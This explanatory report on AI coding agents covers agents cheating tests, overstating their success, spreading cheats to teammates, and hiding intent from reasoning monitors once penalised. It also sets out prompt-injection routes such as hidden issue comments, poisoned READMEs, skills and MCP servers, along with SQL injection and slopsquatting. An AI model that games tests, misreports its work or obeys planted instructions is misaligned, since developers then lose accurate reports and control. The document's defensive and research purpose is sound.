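The code passes the faulty test and gives the wrong answer for 7. An honest agent would leave out the special case, let the test fail and tell the developer that the test is wrong. In everyday work the code is wrong more often than the test, but an agent can still pass the tests by adding a special case for each input they use, and the code still fails on other inputs.

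Agents probably learn this in training. Suppliers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well, including shortcuts that pass the tests. NIST, the US standards institute, describes suppliers' efforts to detect and prevent such reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and linked reinforcement learning to more reward hacking, although the models also differ in other ways. Alibaba's Qwen team found more direct evidence while training a coding model, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

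Rogero notes that the model wrote a justification for the shortcut in 72% of the cases Thaman found, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. A developer who reads only the agent's explanation could easily believe it.

Agents also report success that they have not checked. Misreported work made up over a fifth of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in ordinary sessions, though most of those did little harm. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of real sessions that found agents seriously overstating their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously evading checks on their work in 1.9%. These figures exclude milder cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that such behaviour is more common on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, where developers are least likely to notice it.

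### How often do models cheat?

To measure cheating, Zhong and colleagues changed tests to contradict the written task, and told the models to follow the task and report any flawed tests. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. The researchers built their own harnesses, so the results do not describe any particular product.

When one expected answer in the tests was wrong, GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated on 76% of tasks taken from real software projects but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. When two tests in a real project contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, including objects programmed to count as equal to anything and functions that returned different answers depending on how many times the test had called them.

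These models are now old, but the experiments also showed that small changes to the set-up can make a big difference.

| Change to the set-up | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| A way to hand the task back to a person, real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
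| A way to hand the task back to a person, real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed. A general appeal to be honest may reduce cheating much less. In a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, according to a table that Rogero reproduces. Asking the model to use only methods the task's designer intended raised the rate to 95%. METR tested a different model on different tasks, but it seems plausible that an agent needs an acceptable way to fail. However, the option to hand the task back had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

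Hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at honest tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still add special cases to their code.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures cheating by agents across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

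Since 1 December, Google has routed requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model that cheats often. A tool maker that let Google reroute its requests may therefore have started using Gemini 3.8 Flash without choosing it.

Neither TechRadar nor iAfrica names the harness that Gray Swan used. A model can behave very differently in another harness, so the rates are a better guide to which models to be wary of than to how often a particular tool will cheat. The type of task matters at least as much. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the models did not mention what they had done, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested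 for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

Some evidence suggests that agents' behaviour has recently improved. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier Sol model. OpenAI warns that models may behave better when they recognize a test. Codex is OpenAI's own tool, so the improvement might not carry over to tools that other companies build on the model.

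### Cheating can spread between agents

Many tools now let several agents work on a project together and read one another's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether one agent's cheating affects the others. The experiments used problems from ImpossibleBench in a simple, purpose-built harness, and the instructions always forbade cheating. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

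When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from a single sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A project's rules file could plausibly have the same effect by accident if it defines finishing a task as passing all the tests.

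Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code in the record still cheated. They could still learn from the code how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. Early warnings from honest agents helped a lot. A chat message that named the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

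Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of the others). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a fresh session after a cheat seems sensible.

The danger is probably smaller in ordinary projects than in these experiments, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most tasks. The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A team should therefore test its own combination of agents instead of relying on a supplier's reputation.

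### What do people catch?

Developers reject a lot of what agents produce. Baumann and colleagues studied almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them using Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, which is a saved change to the project. In an earlier release of the data, with about 6,000 sessions, the figure was 44%. In the newer data, people deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing, and agents rewrote most of the remaining uncommitted code.

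Whether a developer keeps an agent's code doesn't reliably show whether the code is right. A developer may delete a temporary script that did its job, or try two designs and keep one. Developers may also keep code that is wrong. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better in those sessions, or people may have checked it less carefully.

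In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. So developers catch many problems, but they have to notice almost all of them themselves. These developers were early adopters working on public code, and others may check less.

A study by METR (2026) found that about half of the AI agents' patches that passed tests were not good enough to merge, even after adjusting for how often maintainers reject acceptable work. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI patches (The Decoder). To measure how often they rejected acceptable work, the researchers mixed in human patches already known to be good (LeadDev). The maintainers rejected many AI patches for failing to fix the underlying problem, not for their style.

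The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the share is probably lower for current ones. METR also notes that, unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. The study shows that the patches needed review, but it provides little evidence of what an agent could eventually achieve with a reviewer's help.

People are also poor judges of how much time an agent saves them. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on projects they knew well and mostly used Cursor when AI was allowed. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but could not measure the effect reliably because many developers kept tasks out of the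 study that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

The slowdown result is out of date because agents have improved so much. But the gap between how fast developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much an agent helps. A developer who enjoys watching an agent produce code quickly may not notice the time spent correcting it.

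### What do automated reviewers catch?

Another model can read an agent's changes, or the log of its work, and flag problems. This works best when the cheating is obvious. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a model was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and that adding tests hidden from the agent improved detection little. Zhong and colleagues found that models caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects, where a suspicious change is easier to explain away.

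An automated reviewer can also find cheating that no test would reveal. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how Cursor had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63% of the fixes that passed the tests were copied from a published answer, which the agent had found on the web or in the project's history. A reviewer could not detect this from the final code alone and would need the agent's log.

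False alarms can make a reviewer much less useful, because most changes are honest. Suppose 2% of changes contain a cheat, and the reviewer catches 65% of those but also flags 5% of honest changes. The 2% and 5% are only illustrative. The share of flags that are real is then:

(0.02 × 0.65) ÷ (0.02 × 0.65 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21

In 1,000 changes, the reviewer would raise 62 flags, of which 13 would be correct, and miss seven cheats. Developers may start ignoring the flags if four in five are wrong. More careful design can reduce false flags. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the flags raised by a simple cheat-detection program were false, but after revision almost none were. However, that program looked for one kind of cheat in one kind of problem, which is far easier than reviewing a whole project.

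Vaid's AI reviewer used the same model as the agents, so it might have shared their blind spots, but it approved only one of 172 cheats. A model can therefore recognize a cheat that it might have written itself, at least when the rule is explicit and the violation is plain. Vaid did not compare this reviewer with one that used another supplier's model.

Misunderstandings are harder for a reviewing model to catch than cheating. If the agent misreads an ambiguous request, a reviewer that uses the same model may well misread it in the same way and approve the result. Using a different supplier's model should help somewhat, and tools that offer several suppliers' models make this easy. But both models may lack the same information, such as how customers use the product. The reviewer should also get the developer's original request, because the agent's summary may already contain the mistake.

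Monitoring the model's written reasoning can catch more. OpenAI's models sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a test, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). But when OpenAI penalized such thoughts in training, the model often kept cheating without stating its intention in its reasoning. A company that builds a tool on a third-party model doesn't control this training and may receive only a summary of the reasoning, so it can rely on monitoring less than the model's supplier can.

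### Is review now the bottleneck?

Some developers think that good tests and occasional human review are enough to check an agent's work. The best models now rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios, and most mistakes in ordinary sessions are easy to reverse. A model that rated the success of the sessions in SWE-chat gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100, and human ratings of a sample were similar. Thaman found that closing loopholes in test environments reduced cheating by a relative 88%. On this view, developers would do better to spend their time on a few risky changes than on reading every line.

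Others argue that checking code now limits progress more than writing it. Agents already draft a large share of GitHub pull requests, and in recent months they wrote nearly all of the committed code in more than half of SWE-chat's sessions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that reviewing more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand is impractical, if not impossible. Rogero expects verification to become a bottleneck as agents' abilities outgrow the methods for checking their work.

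When an agent writes the code, review time limits how many changes a developer can finish. Suppose a change takes three hours to write and one hour to review. A developer who does both finishes two changes in an eight-hour day. If an agent does all the writing, the developer can finish eight. A faster agent or a second one wouldn't increase that number, because reviewing already takes the whole day. The developer could finish more only by reviewing faster or leaving some changes unread.

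The bottleneck argument is stronger for changes whose requirements are hard to test, because the METR study found that passing tests was weak evidence that a maintainer would want the patch. It is weaker for small, reversible changes with good tests. Leaving those unread can be reasonable if the agent cannot edit the tests and someone is watching for failures. Changes to payments, logins or stored data deserve a full review even when every test passes, and so do changes to the tests, because many agents cheat by editing them.

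A team can check whether it is leaving too much unread by reviewing a random sample of the changes it would normally skip. If a developer carefully reads 60 of them and finds no serious mistakes, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the changes it skips contain a serious mistake that such a review would catch. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer would need to read about 300 changes and find no serious mistakes.

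## Is the code secure and maintainable?

On benchmarks built from real security flaws, the best agents now complete most tasks, but attackers could still exploit more than half of their working code. Newer models do better than those from a year ago. There is less evidence on whether agents' code stays easy to change. In the best study, the code of projects that adopted Cursor in 2024 and early 2025 became markedly more complex.

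### How a suggestion copies a flaw

A completion model suggests the code most likely to come next, which is not always the safest. Suppose a developer is adding a product search to the shop from the cache example, and another file already builds its database queries by joining pieces of text. The model may suggest the same pattern:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
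```

This works when a visitor searches for "lamp". But if the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name and the rest becomes part of the query. Since '1' always equals '1', the database returns every product, including any that are not yet on sale. With a more elaborate input, the visitor might fetch customers' addresses from another table. This attack is known as *SQL injection*. The safe version passes the name separately, so the database never treats it as part of the query:

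```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Public code contains many secure and insecure database queries, so models learn to write both in training. If a project already contains an insecure query, the model is more likely to suggest another, because it tends to match the surrounding code.

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable, according to Wu, Ge and colleagues' *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026). In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who used an assistant based on an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Controlled experiments on this question have given mixed results, according to He, Miller and colleagues' *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025). The models in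 the 2021 and 2022 studies are now obsolete.

### What next-edit suggestions add

Next-edit suggestions draw on much more than the code around the cursor. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the public source code of Copilot and another editor, Zed, and found that they also send the model recently viewed code, recent edits (including undone ones), related definitions from other files, an outline of the current file and any error messages. A file that the developer only glanced at can therefore affect a later suggestion. In one reported case, a developer briefly opened a file containing a secret key, and Cursor later suggested the key in plain text. It continued to do so even after the developer added the file to its ignore list.

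Lyu and colleagues identified 12 ways in which a next-edit tool might introduce a flaw or leave one unfixed. They recreated ten situations for each by hand in Copilot, Cursor, Zed and Trae, for a total of 480 runs. The result was insecure in 78% of runs, from 74% in Zed to 81% in Copilot.

| Situation | Insecure result | Share of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The code needs encryption or hashing, with no hint about the method | Suggests a weak method | 57.5% |
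| The developer has viewed a file that contains a secret | Suggests the secret | 77.5% |
| The developer typed a password into the code, then undid it | Suggests the password again | 90% |
| The project's test code handles file paths unsafely | Copies this into production code | 100% |
| The developer starts logging a harmless value | Suggests logging a sensitive one | 87.5% |
| The developer replaces one XML reader with another | Omits the new reader's security settings | 62.5% |

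The researchers built every situation to trigger a particular flaw, so these rates don't show how often the flaws occur in everyday use. In one set of tests, a developer began to fix a vulnerability, and the researchers counted it as a failure if the editor's suggestions stopped before the fix was complete. An editor without suggestions would have left the developer in the same position.

In the same study, the four editors chose weak encryption less often than Zeta, an open model for next-edit suggestions, which chose it in 90% of runs. But they were slightly more likely than Zeta to copy flaws and secrets from the context. A better model may therefore avoid insecure patterns learned in training and still repeat bad code from the developer's own project.

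Developers notice some of these problems. In a survey with 269 usable responses, 81.1% had seen insecure next-edit suggestions, and 62.4% had seen an editor suggest using test data, such as a hardcoded key, in production. But only 12.3% explicitly checked suggestions for security, while 57.2% focused on whether the code worked. More than half accepted suggestions because the code looked clean. Respondents came from one large technology company and one American university, and a third worked in cybersecurity, so other developers may well check less.

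### How secure is an agent's working code?

A benchmark has to score security separately from function, because code that does nothing is secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task involves a feature that a human programmer wrote with a security flaw, which someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They then ran the project's ordinary tests and a separate set of security tests. The old, flawed version passes only the ordinary tests, while the fixed version passes both.

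The most capable combination of model and harness in the original study was Claude Sonnet 4 in the open-source SWE-agent. Its code worked for 57% of tasks but both worked and was secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were exploitable.

The benchmark measures how often agents avoid security mistakes that people have made, in code where such mistakes are easy to make. It does not show that agents write less secure code than people do, because every task comes from a case where a person got the security wrong, so the original programmers would all have scored zero.

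Endor Labs has since run newer models on the version of SusVibes used in the harness comparison described earlier. These results all come from Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, so differences between the rows come mainly from the model. The last column is the secure score divided by the functional score.

| Model in Claude Code | Working code | Working and secure code | Secure share of working code |
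|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The improvement is large, but it may have slowed. Haynes calls the newest models a step change because GPT-6 Astra in Codex reached a secure share of 41.5%, up from 29.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Opus 5 had already reached 44%. Fable 5.1 overtook Opus 5 on the secure score only because it produced more working code, not because a larger share of that code was secure.

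Third-party tools have improved too. The highest secure score in Cursor rose from 24.0% with GPT-5.5 in April to 29% with Claude Fable 5 in June, according to Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026). Endor Labs' *Black Hat 2026* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon later matched that score.

Endor's scores exclude fixes that the model had memorized. According to Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), including them would have given Opus 5 a secure score of 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%. Endor also leaves out some tasks whose security tests are too strict, so its scores are not comparable with those in the original study.

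Endor has a commercial interest, but a separate benchmark supports its main finding. Wu and colleagues turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Agents had to write a single function, a whole file or a large part of a project. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code for 25.1% of tasks. About 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was secure, close to Endor's 30%, although only Endor told agents to follow good security practice.

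Alibaba's Qwen team helped write this study, and one of its models both drafted the tasks and was tested on them. The model ranked in the middle, so it probably gained little from this. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities with complicated fixes. Results are very different on easier tasks, and *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) found that about 80% of agents' working code was secure on a benchmark of short Python problems, even without any help. So none of these percentages measures how much ordinary code is vulnerable.

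### Why tests miss the flaw

Ordinary tests check that the code gives the right answer for the inputs someone thought of. An attacker looks for inputs the tests missed, or for information the code reveals other than through its answer.

One SusVibes task shows the second possibility. The agent had to write the password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its code immediately rejected login attempts for accounts with no usable password. Rejecting them was correct, so the ordinary tests passed. But Django deliberately delays its rejection when a username does not exist, so an unusually fast rejection reveals that the account exists. An attacker could time many attempts to build a list of real usernames, then target those people with fake emails or stolen passwords.

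Tests written by the agent can miss the flaw too. Wu and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3 to write part of a Java program that imports data from uploaded files. Kimi wrote 33 checks of its own, found a bug with corrupt files and fixed it. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It had used the standard way of reading the file format, which lets whoever made the file choose what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader and passed all the tests.

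Some types of flaw are much harder for agents to avoid than others. Across six models, agents wrote working and secure code for 34% of tasks about memory safety, but only 0.7% of tasks about preventing the exposure of private information. Memory safety mostly requires checks close to the code being written. Protecting private information requires knowing which data is private and which users may see it, which task descriptions rarely specify and the code may not show. These agents could not ask anyone, so incomplete descriptions explain part of the failure. Developers can prevent some of these flaws by specifying who may see or do what.

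### Do security instructions help?

With recent models, a one-sentence request for secure code can help a lot. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with a request to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure code, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
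| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder barely changed how much of the code worked. In 2025, much stronger hints had improved security less. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its score on SusVibes rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they asked it to identify the likely weaknesses first, the share of working code fell from 57% to 50%. Newer models seem better at acting on such advice, though the two benchmarks also differ. Even with the reminder, exposure of private information and a few other types of flaw remained almost as common as before.

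Guo and colleagues tested how specific the advice needs to be. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3.6, so Codex and Claude Code were running another company's model. The longest list of advice came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

| Advice given to the agent | Runs that produced working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
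| All 218 OWASP principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Advice written for the exact task | 6.9% |

The small improvements from the reminder and the OWASP principles could be due to chance. That seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, but the studies used different models, and DeepSeek's small gain shows that a reminder does not help every model. The more specific advice clearly worked. "Validate all input" is general, while "code that saves an uploaded file must reject any name that leads outside the uploads folder" specifies what to check and where. Advice for the exact task worked best, but only someone who already knows about the flaw can write it.

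Agents do not build up this advice on their own. In the same study, agents that saw a failing security test fixed the flaw 86% of the time. In a new session, they produced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost exactly as often as agents that had never seen it. None of them had saved the lesson in their rules file or memory. When Guo and colleagues asked them to write a note, they made the mistake much less often on variants of the same problem but did not clearly improve on different problems with the same type of flaw.

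PRECEPT, Guo and colleagues' system, writes more general lessons. It runs the agent on practice tasks, works out which piece of advice was missing or unclear, and rewrites it to cover a whole class of code. It keeps the new version only if the code becomes more secure and still works in fresh runs. This raised the share of working code that was secure from about 80% to at least 97% on new problems. The problems were short, and the method needs tasks with security tests, which many teams lack. A team can still do a simpler version by hand, adding a specific rule to the rules file whenever a review finds a flaw.

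### Does a security review help?

A separate review step can catch flaws that remain. Figma, which makes design software, has agents review every pull request against a shared policy based on 68 past decisions. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the agents caught 50 of 66 real vulnerabilities, all of which had escaped earlier checks by people and conventional scanning tools. At first, only 15% of the agents' warnings were correct. Staff labelled eight weeks of false alarms by hand, which raised the figure to 80%.

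Figma reported these figures itself. It also updates the policy when it finds new bugs, so the policy may already have reflected some of the 66, and the reviewers could do worse on new ones. But a written policy plausibly helps, because it supplies the rules about private data and access that a task description leaves out.

Figma runs Claude Code and Codex side by side because they find different bugs. Wu and colleagues' results also support using more than one model. The best of the six models they tested wrote secure code for 25.1% of the tasks, but at least one of the six did so for 44%. The study did not test whether one model could find the flaws in another's code.

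Human review costs far more than generating the code. Endor spent $672 running Fable 5.1, which produced 156 working changes. Of these, 67 were secure, but nobody could tell which ones without checking all 156. Haynes estimates that the checking would cost $7,800, assuming half an hour per change and $100 an hour.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on *packages*, which are pieces of code that other people publish. Python developers usually download them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from npm. Models sometimes invent plausible package names. In an attack called *slopsquatting*, an attacker registers one of these names and uploads malicious code, which runs when a developer or agent installs the package.

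Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. In 576,000 code samples, they found 205,474 distinct invented names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

Churilov repeated the test on five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. An invented name appeared in 2% to 3% of all answers. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was no longer much worse than the others, but the best commercial models had hardly improved since 2024.

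All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several suppliers. Few people seem to have tried this so far, and only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. Churilov had accidentally left a list of invented names public during that time, but the published names were registered no more often than the unpublished ones. The danger is still real, because at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed, and someone used another for malware after the test.

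Churilov tested the models without a coding tool around them. An agent may do better, because if the package does not exist, the installation fails and the model can correct its mistake. But if an attacker has already registered the package name, the installation succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that when small models ran on a developer's own computer, half of the wrong package names they produced already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Before accepting a new package, a developer should also check who publishes it, how old it is and whether other projects use it.

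### Does the code stay easy to change?

Code can be correct and secure but so tangled that the next change takes twice as long. Benchmarks rarely measure this, because nobody has to work on the code after the test.

He et al. looked for the effect in real projects. They matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor rules file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed. For example, if warnings about the code rose from 100 to 150 in projects that adopted Cursor, but from 100 to 115 in similar projects, the estimated effect would be 150 ÷ 115, an increase of about 30%.

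| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6%, could be chance |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, could be chance |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained, and a further analysis linked them to slower work later. The estimates adjust for project size, so the growth in complexity is not simply a result of having more code.

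The measures are rough. A checker's warnings include false alarms, and its complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow without input from the developers who read it. Adding fewer lines can also reflect better work. A rules file shows only that someone tried Cursor, not how much the project used it, and both groups probably used other AI tools. But the increase in complexity is large, and these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain all of it.

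Acceptance rates for agents' work look more reassuring, but many projects may not have examined the work closely. A study by Watanabe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. However, Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects received no explicit review. The maintainers who examined agents' patches for METR were much harder to satisfy.

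Today's agents may write cleaner code than Cursor did in early 2025, but better scores on security benchmarks are not evidence of this, because those benchmarks do not measure complexity. Agents also write a much larger share of the code now, so smaller problems in each change could still add up to a larger total. A team can check its own project by running the same kind of code checker every month. If complexity grows much faster than the amount of code, the team should simplify the existing code before asking an agent to add more.

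## How can an outsider take control of a coding agent?

An outsider can take control of a coding agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a bug report or a project file. They can also tamper with an add-on the developer installs. The best current models usually ignore planted instructions, though smaller ones sometimes follow them. No model can protect a developer from a tampered add-on, which runs on the developer's computer as an ordinary program.

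### Why a model can obey a stranger

Prompt injection works because the model can't reliably tell an instruction from data worded like one. The harness labels the developer's request, the project's files and the tool results, but the model receives everything, labels included, as one stream of text. It has only learned in training to give some parts more weight than others.

SQL injection has a dependable fix because a database can receive a visitor's text separately from the query. A model has no such separate channel. It has to interpret a bug report to use it, which exposes the model to any instructions in the report.

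Coding agents face a further difficulty because much of what they read contains instructions they should follow. A project's introductory file, the README, lists the commands that install it. An error message may recommend a command to run as a fix, and a bug report often explains how to reproduce the bug. An agent couldn't do its job if it ignored all of these instructions, so it has to judge which ones are legitimate.

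Planted text can do serious harm only if the agent reads text from an untrustworthy source, has access to something valuable (such as a credential or private code), and can change it or send it out. Coding agents often meet all three conditions because they read other people's code, run with the developer's permissions, and can use the command line.

### From a bug report to a leaked credential

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains an attack made through an issue that somebody opened in July 2026 on the GitHub page of Google's agent, Gemini CLI. To a person, the issue looked like an ordinary crash report. Its raw text also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the displayed page but includes in the text that programs receive.

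The project used an agent to check new issues for duplicates. The agent's context included the raw text of each issue, so the model received the hidden comment. The comment was disguised as a maintenance notice for that agent. It contained instructions for the model to use its command-line tool to copy a GitHub token into a variable with a harmless-sounding name.

If the model had requested that command and the harness had run it, any later step that printed or posted the variable would have leaked the token publicly. GitHub automatically blanks out secrets in the logs of automated jobs, but the command encoded the token in a form that the blanking would miss. The attacker could have decoded the leaked token and used it for anything it allowed.

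Nakibly and Babo do not report that the token leaked. They later gave the same issue to five current models with simulated tools, and none followed the instruction. But all five were made by Anthropic or OpenAI, so the test does not show how an agent running on Gemini would have behaved.

An agent that looks for duplicate issues has to read text from strangers, but it does not need a command line or a token with broad permissions. If the agent had had neither, the hidden comment could have done little more than make it give a wrong answer about duplicates.

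### Where attackers can plant instructions

Issues and pull requests are the easiest route, because anyone with a GitHub account can write one. When a developer opened GitHub's online development environment from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. An instruction hidden in the description could make Copilot leak the developer's token, according to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026). Levi's *GitLost* describes another flaw, which let an outsider get GitHub's agent to reveal data from a company's private projects by posting an issue in one of its public ones.

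Opening an unfamiliar project exposes the agent to all its files. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a project, built by Mozilla researchers, that contained no malicious code but could still take over a developer's computer. The README listed normal set-up steps. A package then failed on first use, and the error message recommended a command that fetched the attacker's code from the internet and ran it. An agent following these steps would see only a common error and a plausible remedy.

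*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists many other flaws of this kind. In Windsurf, an instruction in a file's name was enough to make the agent send data out. In Copilot, instructions hidden in source code could get the agent to change the editor's settings so that commands no longer needed the developer's approval.

Rules files are an especially good place to hide malicious instructions, because their purpose is to instruct the agent and many developers download them from strangers. The same is true of a *skill*, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Publishing one takes only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed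 as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with ordinary malware.

An instruction file does not have to be part of the project to target a coding agent. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described one in a Downloads folder that was written to get Codex to install a malicious package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

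Web pages can contain instructions too. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, visiting a website with hidden instructions could make the agent run commands without approval. MCP servers are even riskier, because whoever runs the server can put instructions in the tool descriptions it gives the model.

An MCP server may also run on the developer's own computer, where it can do harm without fooling the model. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (December 2026) reported on servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, before the agent made any tool calls, the servers started programs that steal data and tamper with the clipboard.

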